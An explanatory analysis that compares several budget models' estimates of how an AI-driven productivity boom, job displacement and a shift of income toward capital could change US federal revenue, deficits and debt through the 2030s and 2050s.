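If revenue and every kind of noninterest spending kept their baseline shares of GDP, only the 7 points from existing debt and interest rates would remain. The historical record doesn't support that assumption, because it excludes Social Security and the major health programs, whose shares of GDP have not held steady. The economists do not divide the 30 points among programs, but discretionary spending probably accounts for only a small part under their method. If GDP were 5 percent larger in 2036, the same appropriations would equal about 4.6 percent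 of GDP instead of 4.8 percent, and a gap of that size would add up to about 6 points by 2056.

Much of the gain therefore depends on pensions and health care. The Social Security part looks fairly secure, since the law indexes pensions to prices and they already fall well behind wages in the baseline. The Medicare part looks weaker because it rests on the CBO's practice of leaving ten years of spending unchanged, although health costs have historically grown faster than GDP and Congress has often responded to rising costs with larger subsidies. An estimate between 7 and 39 points seems more realistic than either figure, but the available data can't narrow the range much further.

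### Debt still rises

Even with the full gain, debt would end at roughly 135 percent of GDP, well above the previous record of 106 percent, set in the 1940s. Faster growth would offset only about half of the increase the CBO projects. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, also conclude that AI might slow the rise in debt without reversing it. Their figure of 126 percent for the most optimistic scenario comes from the scenarios in which the top quintile takes all the gains. Debt ends about ten points higher when everyone shares in them.

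Auerbach and Gale estimate that, without extra growth, Congress would need permanent tax increases or spending cuts worth 2.33 percent of GDP, starting in 2027, to keep debt at its current share of GDP through 2056. That is about $707 billion a year in today's economy. The half point of productivity growth might cover around half of that amount, provided that lawmakers didn't use the gains for new spending or tax cuts.

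It is not obvious that pensions should rise as fast as wages. Some people think benefits should guarantee a minimum standard of living, in which case a pension that keeps its purchasing power is enough, and many retirees would also gain from rising share prices. Others judge need by comparison with the rest of society and would want pensions to keep up. Lawmakers would face a similar choice over roads, research and defense. They could let government become a smaller share of a richer economy or use the growth to pay for more public services.

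Dynan and colleagues found no clear guidance in economic theory on whether deficits should be larger or smaller in the meantime, even after considering the likely response of private saving. If future generations will be richer, saving less now would share some of their gains with people alive today. But AI may also raise the return on investment, which is a reason to save more.

The economists doubt that a richer public would make the debt easier to deal with, even though people could more easily afford higher taxes. Inflation-adjusted median personal income in the United States is more than 50 percent higher than it was half a century ago, yet there is still little public support for raising taxes or reducing benefits.

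## What changes if gains go to the top, jobs are lost or owners of capital take all?

Dynan and colleagues assume that AI raises every income by the same percentage when they estimate the 39-point reduction in debt. They estimate a 49-point reduction in each of their other three scenarios, but the reasons differ.

### When the top fifth gets everything

The top-quintile scenario has the same growth as the shared-growth one, so GDP is 16 percent above the baseline in 2056. Households outside the top quintile get none of that extra income, only the growth that the CBO projects. They are no poorer than in the baseline, but they fall further behind the top.

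The highest-income fifth of households paid 70 percent of federal taxes in 2022, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *The Distribution of Household Income, 2022* (2026). Their average tax rate was 25.9 percent, compared with 20.6 percent for all households, so they must have received about 56 percent of income. If they took the whole gain from AI, their income in 2056 would be about 29 percent above the baseline, and their share of all income would rise to about 62 percent.

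Shifting pay to top earners raises income tax receipts but lowers payroll tax receipts. Suppose an unmarried worker who earns $60,000 gets a $5,000 raise. The government collects about $600 of it in income tax, at a 12 percent rate, and $765 in payroll tax. If the $5,000 goes instead to an executive paid $1 million, the government collects $1,850 in income tax but only $145 in payroll tax, at the basic Medicare rate, because the executive's pay is far above the ceiling for Social Security tax. The total rises from about $1,365 to $1,995.

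Spending on Medicaid and the Children's Health Insurance Program is also higher than in the shared-growth scenario, because fewer families earn too much to qualify. The economists assumed the saving on the two programs would be one-third smaller, rather than modeling the effect in detail. They left out any change in Social Security benefits, which they expect to be very small within thirty years because earnings affect benefits only after people retire.

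For taxes, they applied the top quintile's 25.9 percent rate to all the additional GDP. A rough check gives nearly their answer. The additional income averages about 7 percent of GDP over the thirty years, and taxing it at a rate 5.3 points higher raises almost 0.4 percent of GDP a year. Over the whole period, that lowers debt by about 11 points, though the extra health spending offsets part of the reduction.

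The true rate could be higher or lower than 25.9 percent. The top 1 percent of households paid about 30 percent during the pandemic years, according to the Tax Foundation, so revenue would be higher if the gains went mainly to those households. But the CBO counts capital gains as income only when people sell their assets. If much of the new wealth stayed in unsold shares, the government would collect less than the average rate implies.

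### Does the current system redistribute enough?

Judging by the same CBO figures, households outside the top quintile pay about 14 percent of their income in federal taxes. When a dollar of income moves from them to the top quintile, federal receipts therefore rise by about 12 cents. Without new legislation, most of those 12 cents would reduce the debt, and very little would reach the people who missed out on the gains.

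Some people would consider this response sufficient because they think taxes and benefits should narrow the gap in market incomes by a chosen amount, but need not guarantee any particular distribution afterwards. The Congressional Budget Office finds that taxes and means-tested benefits (those reserved for people with low incomes) reduced inequality more in 2022 than in most years since 1979. The Peter G. Peterson Foundation reports that from 1982 to 2022 the income of the poorest fifth grew by 57 percent before taxes and benefits, and by 105 percent after them.

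Others would want the system to become more progressive as market incomes diverge. Dynan and colleagues give three arguments: an extra dollar is worth more to a poor household than to a rich one, people's well-being depends partly on how they compare with others, and large fortunes can give a few people too much political power. CBO data support the concern that the current system would not keep up. Even after taxes and benefits, inequality rose from 1979 to 2022, and the top 1 percent's share of after-tax income went from 7 to 14 percent.

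The Tax Foundation stresses that the federal tax system relies heavily on high earners and has become more progressive over three decades. But the top 1 percent pay a larger share of federal taxes mainly because they have a larger share of income. Between 1979 and 2022, their share of federal taxes rose from 14 to 27 percent, while their share of income before taxes and benefits rose from 9 to 18 percent. Most of the added redistribution came from lower taxes and larger benefits at the bottom, and much of it was health coverage, which a family can't use to pay rent. Medicaid and children's health coverage grew from 9 to 48 percent of the poorest fifth's income.

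Congress has acted on both views. It expanded Medicaid, created health insurance subsidies and increased tax credits for low earners, but it also passed large tax cuts in 2017 and 2025 and large benefit cuts in 2025. The economists suggest that lawmakers who want more redistribution could restore some tax rules from the mid-2010s or earlier and spend the revenue on wider eligibility for health or housing assistance. Lawmakers could also fund services that everyone can use, such as preschool, care for older people or public transportation, which might win more votes and carry less stigma.

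The extra 10 points of debt reduction are worth about a third of a percent of GDP a year, or $100 billion in today's economy. Congress could spend that much on other households and still end with the same debt as in the shared-growth scenario. But by 2056 those households would be missing income worth about 7 percent of baseline GDP, so replacing most of it would require new taxes or more borrowing.

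### Why job losses don't change the debt estimate

The third scenario adds job losses to the same growth and upward shift of income. AI displaces one occupation after another, perhaps call-center workers first and some types of lawyers later. New jobs appear, but many laid-off workers lack the skills for them. After a decade, unemployment is one percentage point higher than in the baseline and labor force participation is one point lower.

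Dynan and colleagues put the number of people affected at any given time at about 3 million, or 2 percent of a labor force of roughly 170 million. This is probably too low, because the unemployment rate is a share of the labor force, while the participation rate is a share of all adults, of whom there are about 275 million. One percentage point of each comes to about 4.4 million people. Even 3 million is well above the 1.5 million to 2 million manufacturing jobs the United States lost to competition from China between 2000 and 2007.

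The debt estimate stays the same because the economists assume that the remaining workers make up for the lost labor with longer hours or better skills. If longer hours alone made up for it, someone who works 40 hours a week would have to work about one more hour. Under this assumption, GDP, the labor share and the distribution of income are the same as in the top-quintile scenario, and so is tax revenue.

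Some evidence suggests that an economy can recover in this way even if the people who lost their jobs do not. The economists cite research by Autor and colleagues, who found that the places most exposed to Chinese imports generally regained all their lost employment, but almost entirely because new people entered the local labor market. Feigenbaum and Gross found something similar for telephone operators. A decade after mechanical switches replaced them, they tended to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work.

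Losing a job can also do lasting harm. Sullivan and von Wachter estimated that men who lost long-held jobs were much more likely to die in the following year than comparable men who kept theirs, and they still found a difference two decades later.

If nothing replaced the lost labor, the deficit would also grow. Suppose GDP were 2 percent lower, while federal spending other than interest stayed the same in dollars. That spending is about 21 percent of GDP in the 2056 baseline, so the annual deficit would be larger by about 0.4 percent of GDP. Over 25 years this would add roughly 10 percent of GDP to the debt, canceling the benefit from the upward shift of income. The real effect would probably be smaller, since displaced workers might earn less than average and some federal spending would fall along with GDP. Debt would still end well below the baseline.

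The speed of job losses also matters. If demand for an occupation declines gradually, some workers retire and young people choose other careers, so companies lay off fewer people. The economists assume a moderate pace in both job-loss scenarios. A sudden wave of layoffs would leave much less time for other labor to make up for the lost jobs.

### How lightly the government would tax AI's profits

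In the fourth scenario, productivity growth rises by a full percentage point a year. GDP is 9 percent above the baseline after one decade, 21 percent after two and 35 percent after three. Over the same period, unemployment rises by two percentage points and labor force participation falls by four. The economists treat this as a 6 percent reduction in the number of workers, or about 10 million people today. But if participation is counted as a share of all adults, the reduction is about 14 million.

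Owners of capital in the top quintile receive all the additional income. People who keep their jobs earn the same as in the baseline and get somewhat more public services, while those who lose their jobs are presumably worse off. If labor starts with 60 percent of national income, its share falls to about 44 percent, or to about 42 percent if the displaced workers' pay also goes to capital. The second case nearly reverses the initial 60-40 split between labor and capital.

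Twice the boost to productivity growth should reduce debt by almost twice as much. If the gains went to both labor and capital in the top quintile and the government taxed them at 25.9 percent, debt in 2056 would be 94 points below the baseline. It would be about 81 percent of GDP, lower than it is today. To see what happens when the gains go only to capital, the economists estimated a separate tax rate:

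| Type of income | Calculation | Tax rate |
|---|---|---|
| New investments that only just cover their financing costs | Rough average of 6% for equipment and 21% for buildings | 10% |
| Capital gains, allowing for deferral and stepped-up basis | One-third of 25.9% | 9% |
| Existing assets and excess profits | 1 − (1 − 0.09) × (1 − 0.21) | 28% |
| All capital income from AI | Half at 10%, half at 28% | 19% |
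| The same income after possible tax evasion | Reduced by assumption | 15% |

The 28 percent rate combines the 21 percent corporate tax with the 9 percent that shareholders pay on what remains.

The economists cut the additional tax revenue by 42 percent because the final rate of 15 percent is 42 percent below 25.9 percent. The working paper calls 25.9 percent the "overall average tax rate", and in their column Dynan and colleagues compare the capital rate with the rate on "income generally". Both descriptions are misleading because 25.9 percent is the average for the top quintile only. The 15 percent rate on capital is only 27 percent below the 20.6 percent that all households pay. The debt calculation still uses the right comparison, since it starts from a case in which the government taxes the gains at 25.9 percent.

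The lower rate makes such a large difference because the additional income averages about an eighth of GDP over the thirty years. Taxing it at 15 percent instead of 25.9 percent costs the government about 1.4 percent of GDP a year, which adds up to a little over 40 points of debt. Interest on that debt accounts for most of the rest of the gap between 94 and 49.

By the same reasoning, each percentage point on the capital tax rate changes the 2056 debt ratio by about 4 points. The adjustment for tax evasion therefore matters, but the economists give no source for it. Without the adjustment, the rate would be 19 percent and debt would fall by about 66 points instead of 49.

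On the other hand, 10 percent looks like too high an estimate of the tax rate on the kind of investment AI requires. The Congressional Research Service's *CRS Model Estimates of Marginal Effective Tax Rates on Investment* (2025) puts the rate on new corporate investment at 3.3 percent for equipment and 1.8 percent for software. For research and development, the rate is minus 47.2 percent, meaning the tax system subsidizes this spending. Buildings raise the average for all new corporate investment except land and inventories to about 7 percent, down from 12.5 percent before the 2025 tax law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025). If AI investments were taxed at 5 percent instead of 10, the final rate would be about 13 percent and debt would fall by about 41 points.

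The split between ordinary returns and excess profits matters more. If a few dominant companies earned very high profits, so that three-quarters of the income fell into the 28 percent category, the final rate would be close to 19 percent even after the adjustment for evasion, and debt would fall by about 64 points. Reasonable changes to the assumptions can therefore produce reductions of about 40 to 65 points. This scenario's 49-point reduction matches the top-quintile scenario's only by coincidence.

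### More revenue, but a smaller share of income

A simplified example shows how receipts can grow and shrink at the same time. Suppose national income is 100 and the government collects 20.6 percent of it. AI then adds 16 or 35 to income, as in the scenarios:

| Who gets the extra income | Total income | Receipts | Receipts as a share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra income | 100 | 20.6 | 20.6% |
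| Everyone, taxed at 20.6% | 116 | 23.9 | 20.6% |
| Top quintile, taxed at 25.9% | 116 | 24.7 | 21.3% |
| Owners of capital, taxed at 15% | 135 | 25.9 | 19.1% |

When owners of capital take everything, the government collects about 25 percent more money than it would have without AI, the largest amount in the table. But the economy has grown by 35 percent, so receipts fall as a share of income.

If spending other than interest kept pace with GDP, the lower revenue share would add roughly 20 percentage points to the debt-to-GDP ratio over thirty years. Faster growth would offset part of that by shrinking the existing debt relative to GDP. After higher interest costs, this effect lowered the ratio by 7 points in the shared-growth scenario, and it might lower it by about 14 with twice the productivity boost. By this rough calculation, debt would end a few points above the baseline.

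This is a harsh test, because current law already lets pensions fall behind wages. But it shows that the improvement in the capital scenario depends entirely on restrained spending, at a time when millions of people would be asking the government for help. The top-quintile scenario is less fragile, because wealthier households pay a higher tax rate, so receipts would grow faster than GDP.

### Assumptions that could change the results

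In the capital scenario, the economists assume that machines and software make up for the lost workers. This takes a large but plausible amount of investment. In a standard growth model where labor has a weight of 60 percent, replacing 6 percent of the labor requires about 10 percent more capital, on top of the investment that faster growth brings anyway. If companies had to compete with the government for the savings to pay for it, interest rates could rise more than the economists assume.

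Dynan and colleagues also leave out the tax effect of displaced workers' pay becoming profits, but the simplified example gives an idea of its size. In that example, 6 percent of workers earning average pay would receive 3.6 of the original 100. Taxing that income at 15 percent instead of 20.6 percent would lower receipts by only 0.2, from about 25.9 to 25.7. If the displaced workers earned twice the average and paid 25.9 percent in tax, receipts would drop by 0.8, to about 25.1, or 18.6 percent of income. The omission therefore matters little at this scale but would matter much more if AI displaced a far larger share of highly paid workers.

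The estimates also leave out benefits that people would receive automatically under current law after losing their jobs, such as unemployment insurance, Medicaid and food assistance. If each of the 14 million people affected by 2056 cost the federal government an extra $10,000 a year in today's dollars, the annual cost would reach nearly half a percent of today's GDP. Because the job losses build up gradually, this would add about 7 percentage points of GDP to the debt over thirty years, or somewhat less if the economy grew faster. At $20,000 per person, it would add about 14 points. Many of these people would also lose health insurance from their employers, increasing pressure on Congress to expand public coverage. People who spend years out of work would later receive smaller Social Security pensions, which would offset a small part of the cost.

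The effect on consumer demand is harder to estimate. Owners of capital save more than workers do, so if income shifts to owners, companies could be able to produce more than people want to buy. The economists recognize that this gap could last for years, not only during recessions, but they do not pursue the problem.

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) show why companies might not stop this on their own. In one of their examples, a company that automates a job saves 70 percent of the worker's wage. The worker then spends less, and companies in the same market together lose sales worth 35 percent of the wage. With ten equal competitors, the company that automated bears only a tenth of that loss, so it has a strong reason to automate, as does every other company. When there are very many competitors, companies automate twice as many jobs as would be best for their combined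 profits. The basic model covers a single market in which wages are fixed and owners spend none of their profits, but the researchers find that relaxing these assumptions does not remove the problem.

Owners would spend some of their gains, though possibly not much. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) estimates that a dollar of AI profits built into asset values adds only about 1.6 cents to consumer spending. Comparing that figure with spending from wages exaggerates the difference, because people always spend less of a rise in share prices than of a paycheck. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), a stress test of rapid AI adoption, describes an economy in which displaced workers cut their spending while AI keeps raising output, so consumption falls but measured GDP holds steady or grows.

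Demand would come from companies as well as consumers, since companies would buy a great deal of equipment to build data centers and replace workers with machines. The Federal Reserve could also cut interest rates to encourage more spending. Lower rates would reduce the government's interest bill, which could offset some of the lost tax revenue. If those responses were too weak, GDP would not reach 35 percent above the baseline, and more people would lose their jobs than the scenario assumes.

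## Do other budget models reach the same result?

In most other models, an AI boom also improves the federal budget, but several include costs that Dynan and colleagues exclude, such as support for people who lose their jobs, which offset much of the gain. The other models' projections are also shorter, mostly ending in 2035 or 2036 instead of 2056. In one model, faster growth increases deficits because it raises interest rates and the price of health care.

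### The revenue lost when income shifts to capital

The Budget Lab at Yale University, a policy research center, published two studies on this in 2026. In the second, from July, John Iselin and Ryan Nunn estimated AI's effect on revenue alone, up to 2030. In their rapid-growth scenario, GDP grows by 3.3 percent a year while labor's share of income falls. Axios reports that this scenario raises federal revenue in 2030 by $216 billion, about a tenth of the $2.2 trillion deficit that the CBO projects for that year. When AI adds only a little growth, revenue hardly changes.

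The $216 billion is an upper estimate. It equals 3.3 percent of the CBO's baseline revenue, and that percentage matches the growth rate only by coincidence. According to the extracts in TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*, the gain would be roughly twice as large if labor and capital kept their 2026 shares of income. That would be about $430 billion, or a fifth of the deficit.

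In Dynan and colleagues' capital scenario, the light tax on profits cuts the debt reduction from 94 points to 49, which is about the same proportional loss. Revenue in 2030 and debt in 2056 are very different measures, so the match may be partly luck. Still, two separate calculations suggest that a shift toward capital could cost the government about half of what it would otherwise gain.

The Yale figures also imply that revenue would fall as a share of GDP, as in the capital scenario. If GDP would otherwise grow by 2 percent a year, four years of 3.3 percent growth would leave it about 5 percent larger than it would have been, while revenue would be 3.3 percent larger.

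Iselin and Nunn also find that revenue rises if AI widens the gaps between workers' wages and falls if AI narrows them. Iselin told Axios that without substantial changes to how the United States taxes capital income, the government would be "leaving a lot of revenue on the table".

### What happens when people stop working

The Budget Lab's first study, from May, covers spending and debt as well. It uses a nine-equation model of the economy to simulate fiscal years 2026 to 2035. According to the model's documentation, interest rates respond to growth and debt, and spending adjusts automatically when growth changes. Users enter any change in federal receipts themselves, as a share of GDP. If they don't, revenue presumably keeps pace with the economy no matter who receives the income, so the model would not capture the loss that Iselin and Nunn later estimated.

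The researchers raised annual productivity growth from 1.8 percent, the average of the past decade, to 2.5 percent. Fortune (2026) reports that this was the median expectation for 2025 to 2030 among economists in a survey. The results for debt, from Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026), depend on what happens to workers:

| Case | Debt in 2035, share of GDP |
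|---|---|
| No AI productivity surge | 118% |
| Faster growth with full employment | 100.3% |
| Faster growth, fewer people in the labor force, $5,500 a year for each displaced worker | about 108% |
| The same, with $42,000 a year for each displaced worker | about 112% |

With full employment, debt stays near its current share of GDP, and the 2035 deficit is 3.7 percent of GDP instead of 6.2 percent. If the faster growth lasted all ten years, GDP would end about 7 percent larger, which alone would lower the debt ratio from 118 to about 110 percent. Smaller deficits during the decade must account for the rest of the reduction.

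The two benefit levels correspond to current unemployment benefits and the average value of retirement benefits. Most of the damage to the debt ratio comes from people no longer working, which reduces output and tax revenue, and withholding support would not prevent that. Raising the benefit by $36,500 per person adds only about 4 points to the ratio, so the first $5,500 should add less than 1 point. Even with no support, debt would reach about 107 percent of GDP. These estimates don't support Fortune's conclusion that AI could completely reverse the rise in debt only if the government gave displaced workers no support.

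Third Way, a center-left think tank, cites the Budget Lab's estimate that the 2035 deficit would shrink by 0.8 percent of GDP after accounting for the cost of helping workers. That is about a third of the 2.5-point reduction with full employment.

Not everyone expects so many people to leave the labor force. Axios notes that rapid productivity growth coincided with full employment in the 1960s and late 1990s, but the forecasters whose views the Budget Lab used expect participation to fall significantly this time. ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026) argues that displaced workers are unlikely to leave the labor market permanently. If ITIF is right, the full-employment result is the better guide, at least after a period of adjustment.

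### Five costs of an AI boom

In *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026) include more of the possible costs than the Yale researchers do. Ben Harris and William Overcash work at Brookings, and Neil Mehrotra works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. They simulated ten years under four scenarios: a traditional productivity boom that benefits the whole economy, a boom that disrupts the labor market, a boom centered on health care, and all three combined.

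In the best case, a once-in-a-generation productivity boom cuts the annual deficit from roughly 6 percent of GDP to 2 percent. Bove (2026), in *AI’s $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*, puts the saving at $2.2 trillion in 2036. But five effects specific to AI could take back more than half of it:

1. Better medicine could help people live longer. In a highly disruptive scenario, 3 million more people of retirement age would be alive in 2036, and they would draw Social Security and Medicare.
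2. Income could move from wages to profits, which the government taxes more lightly.
3. About 6 million fewer people could be working by 2036. They would pay less tax, and more of them would need food assistance or disability benefits.
4. Heavy investment in chips and data centers could push up interest rates, adding around $60 billion to the government's annual interest bill by 2036.
5. Rival countries could spend more on their armed forces to keep up with American AI, and the United States might respond with more than $350 billion of extra defense spending over the decade.

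These costs total half of $2.2 trillion, or $1.1 trillion a year. Interest accounts for $60 billion of that, and defense spending on the arms race averages $35 billion a year, about 3 percent of the total. If each additional retiree cost the $42,000 that the Budget Lab uses for retirement benefits, 3 million would cost about $126 billion. These three costs add up to roughly $220 billion, or somewhat more in 2036 prices, so lost jobs and the lighter tax on capital must account for most of the remaining $900 billion or so.

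Harris and colleagues also describe the initial improvement as "about 5 percentage points of GDP", although a drop from 6 to 2 percent is only four. The larger figure probably measures the change from what the deficit would be in 2036 without AI, and the smaller one the change from today's roughly 6 percent. Jessica Riedl, a Brookings fellow whose estimate comes next, equates $834 billion with 1.8 percent of GDP in 2036, which implies a GDP of about $46 trillion. On that basis, the $2.2 trillion improvement is 4.7 percent of GDP, or about five points, and a deficit that ends at 2 percent would have been 6.7 percent without AI. If the five effects offset more than half of this improvement, the deficit in 2036 would still be above 4 percent of GDP.

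The 1990s boom is a partial counterexample to the second effect. Bove cites earlier Brookings research that found the boom raised tax revenue by 2.2 percent of GDP, mainly through taxes on capital gains. An AI boom could do the same for a few years even if wages lagged, but the revenue gains of the 1990s faded within a decade.

### What higher interest rates could cost

Riedl (2026), in *Even an AI-Sparked Economic Miracle Will Not Save the Federal Budget*, estimated each part of the budget separately instead of building a model of the whole economy. She assumed that AI adds one percentage point to annual productivity growth, about as much as the technology boom did from 1995 to 2005. Tax revenue would be $143 billion higher in 2028 and $834 billion higher in 2036. Her calculation for 2036 then runs roughly as follows:

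| Item | Effect on the 2036 budget |
|---|---|
| Extra revenue and small savings on government staff | +$1,000 billion |
| Cost of displaced workers | −$250 billion |
| Higher interest rates | −$240 billion |
| Interest saved because deficits are smaller | about +$90 billion |
| Net improvement | about $600 billion |

The $1 trillion in the first line is generous. Riedl itemizes savings of $30 billion from a smaller federal workforce and $20 billion to $50 billion from less fraud and fewer improper payments, which together account for at most half of the gap between $834 billion and $1 trillion. She also expects the cost of installing AI systems to cancel such savings for about a decade. Starting from $834 billion, the same steps leave about $450 billion.

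Her estimate of the displacement cost is also uncertain. She uses 25 percent of the new revenue, but gives a range of 15 to 40 percent, depending on whether AI mainly causes mid-career layoffs or keeps young people out of good first jobs.

Riedl differs most from Harris and colleagues on the interest cost. Riedl assumes that interest rates rise by 0.4 percentage points, near the middle of a range of 0.2 to 0.7 from studies by the International Monetary Fund and the accounting firm Ernst & Young. The resulting cost of $240 billion implies that the higher rate applies to about $60 trillion of debt. On that much debt, the $60 billion cost from Harris and colleagues would correspond to an increase of only 0.1 points. At the top of Riedl's range, the cost would be about $420 billion, and the net improvement would shrink to around $400 billion.

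In Riedl's article, AI would remove $600 billion of a $4.4 trillion deficit in 2036, or a little over an eighth. That deficit assumes "current policies" and is well above the roughly $3.1 trillion implied by Harris and colleagues' figures. The same $600 billion would be nearly a fifth of the lower amount. Part of the pessimism in Riedl's article therefore comes from her higher deficit projection and has little to do with AI.

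Riedl expects AI to do little to reduce spending on the largest programs. Higher wages would raise workers' future Social Security benefits as well as their payroll taxes, and longer lives would raise pension costs. AI could reduce health care paperwork, which accounts for about a quarter of the country's health spending, but providers and insurers have kept many past efficiency gains for themselves. Earlier diagnosis can save money on treatment or lead to unnecessary treatment. Riedl assumes that modest health savings and modest pension costs cancel out.

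Riedl's article is partly a reply to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who has said rapid growth might balance the budget on its own. Riedl estimates that this would require productivity growth to rise permanently from 1.5 percent a year to about 5.5 percent, before counting higher interest rates and support for displaced workers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also claimed that the country can grow its way out of debt. *AI Won't Fix Our Debt* (Wolfers, 2026) rejects that claim because even optimistic forecasters don't expect enough growth.

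### How faster growth could make deficits bigger

The exception is a model described in *Can AI avert the impending federal budget crisis?*, a May 2026 opinion column in the Washington Examiner. The column disputes the Trump administration's projection that 3 percent annual growth, tariffs and lower interest rates would together halve the deficit over ten years. The economist Mark Warshawsky probably wrote the column. Its "economic growth, healthcare, and budget model" closely resembles the one in *A Unified Long-Run Macroeconomic Projection of Health Care Spending*, a working paper by Warshawsky, Mantus and Pang from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank.

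The model raises productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.7 percent a year, with these results for 2035:

| | Slower growth | Faster growth |
|---|---|---|
| GDP per person | $102,000 | $110,000 |
| Health spending, share of GDP | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| Interest rate on federal debt after inflation | 2.53% | 3.04% |
| Federal deficit, share of GDP | 7.2% | 7.9% |

People are richer and tax revenue rises, but federal spending rises by more, partly because of what economists call cost disease. When AI raises productivity and pay elsewhere, hospitals have to match the higher pay even though a nurse still cares for the same number of patients, so the price of care rises relative to other prices. In the model, that relative price rises 1.8 percent a year, compared with 1.1 percent when growth is slower. Insurance shields patients from most of the increase, so they don't cut back much, and people want more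 care as they get richer.

The government pays for about half of all health care, so the extra 0.7 percent of GDP in health spending costs it about 0.35 percent of GDP. An interest rate half a point higher eventually costs another 0.5 percent, because debt is about equal to GDP. These two effects total about 0.85 percent of GDP, but the deficit grows by 0.7 percent, so changes in tax revenue and all other programs must together offset only about 0.15 percent.

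That small offset is the unusual part of the result. The interest rate assumption is fairly mild, since a 0.9-point productivity boost raises rates by only about half a point, while the CBO expects rates to rise roughly as much as productivity growth. But in the CBO's projections much federal spending doesn't keep up with faster economic growth, and in this result it apparently does. GDP per person is about 8 percent higher in the faster-growth case, so if Congress kept annual appropriations at the same dollar amount, their share of GDP would fall by nearly 0.4 points, cancelling about half of the increase in the deficit.

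The health assumption accounts for the other half. In the model, health care gets none of the productivity gains from AI, on the grounds that the sector has been slow to adopt it. If hospitals became efficient enough to keep health spending at 21 percent of GDP, the government would save about 0.35 percent of GDP. With both changes, faster growth would leave the deficit roughly unchanged.

*The Fiscal Frontier* (Harris, Mehrotra and So, 2025) also finds that AI's effects on health care could raise or lower the deficit. It simulated how AI could affect death rates, the price of care and the demand for it. The effect on the annual deficit in 2044 ranged from an increase of 1.63 percent of GDP to a decrease of 0.82 percent. AI raises the government's costs if it extends lives or creates expensive new treatments, and lowers them if it makes existing care cheaper.

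Job losses from AI could also weaken the cost disease. *Policy steps in the federal budget and health care* (Warshawsky, Mantus and Pang, 2024) traces much of the rise in health costs to labor shortages, which hit inefficient sectors hardest. If AI pushed millions of people out of office work, hospitals might find it easier to hire receptionists and care assistants, though not surgeons. Health costs might therefore rise least in the kind of AI boom that harms workers most.

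### Which assumptions drive the differences

The main results are as follows:

| Model | Horizon | Growth assumption | Treatment of capital income | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynan and colleagues | 2056 | TFP growth 0.5 or 1 point higher | 15% tax rate where capital takes all the gains | Debt lower by 39 or 49 points of GDP |
| Budget Lab, July | 2030 | GDP growth of 3.3% a year | Labor share falls, halving the revenue gain | Revenue up to $216 billion higher |
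| Budget Lab, May | 2035 | Productivity growth of 2.5% instead of 1.8% | No automatic shift toward capital | Debt at 100% of GDP instead of 118%, or 108–112% with job losses |
| Harris and colleagues | 2036 | Once-in-a-generation productivity boom | Shift toward capital is one of five costs | Deficit at 2% of GDP, or above 4% after the costs |
| Riedl | 2036 | Productivity growth 1 point higher | A risk, with no separate estimate | Deficit about $600 billion lower |
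| Washington Examiner | 2035 | Productivity growth of 2.7% instead of 1.8% | No shift described | Deficit at 7.9% of GDP instead of 7.2% |

The models' estimates are closer once the costs are included. Riedl's $600 billion is about 1.3 percent of GDP. The Budget Lab's estimate with support for workers is 0.8 percent, and Harris and colleagues' is at most about 2.3 percent. It therefore seems reasonable to expect a boom of this size to reduce the deficit by 1 or 2 percent of GDP by the mid-2030s, though the Washington Examiner column warns that this improvement could disappear. The deficit is already about 6 percent of GDP, so most of it would remain.

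Harris and colleagues find that GDP growth affects the deficit far more than any other variable. The growth boosts in these models are modest by some standards, making the economy roughly 7 to 10 percent larger after a decade. The Irish Times' *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* (2025) reports projected gains from AI by 2034 of around 10 percent from JPMorgan, 15 percent from Goldman Sachs and 20 percent from the accounting firm PwC. Baker (2026), in *The Democrats Are Back and the Deficit Hawks Are Singing*, argues that the huge investment in data centers makes sense only if productivity surges, and that budget projections leave out such a surge. The CBO added an AI adjustment of only a tenth of a percentage point a year to its baseline in February 2026, the first time it had done so according to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*.

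However, faster growth doesn't guarantee a smaller deficit. The column's model has a larger boost to growth than the Budget Lab's May study but still produces a larger deficit, because the two treat spending differently. Growth reduces the deficit considerably if Congress lets program spending grow more slowly than the economy and hospitals share in the productivity gains, but it may not help at all if spending keeps pace with the economy and health care gets more expensive.

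Job losses are the next most important factor, removing up to two-thirds of the improvement in the Budget Lab's May study. A shift toward capital could halve the revenue gain, but only the July study isolates that effect, and no model in the table combines it with the column's health costs. A boom that brought both the shift and those costs could produce larger deficits than the column projects. Tax receipts still rise in dollars in all of these models, including the one in which deficits get worse.

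## Could AI make tax receipts fall outright?

The case for an outright fall comes from RAND. Price and Suresh published their report on August 25, 2026, twelve days after CNews warned that AI would bring down tax receipts. It fits that headline much better than the study by Dynan and colleagues. Their simulations suggest that federal revenue is highly vulnerable to AI that replaces workers. Companies would pay more tax on their higher profits, but not enough to make up the loss unless Congress raised corporate tax rates significantly. The report puts the share of federal revenue from taxes on labor at 84 percent. A November brief for policymakers, *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Price, Martineau and Wenger, 2026), puts it at about two-thirds, which is easier to defend.

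RAND's simulations assume that AI displaces large numbers of people and estimate the effect on revenue. They are not a prediction that revenue will collapse. *The Future of AI Policy Is the Future of Competing Demands*, a broader overview of RAND's research, describes potential benefits for productivity and the federal debt, but says that even the best analysis gives only limited insight into the effects on jobs.

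### Jobs and prices

Price and Suresh consider four scenarios, which differ in whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether AI companies charge monopoly prices or roughly what the AI costs to run. They apply all four to a hypothetical economy in which AI replaces all human labor, and to a transition in which it displaces 10 percent of the workforce. That transition is at the low end of what RAND considers plausible, since the November brief estimates that AI could displace 10 to 15 percent of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years.

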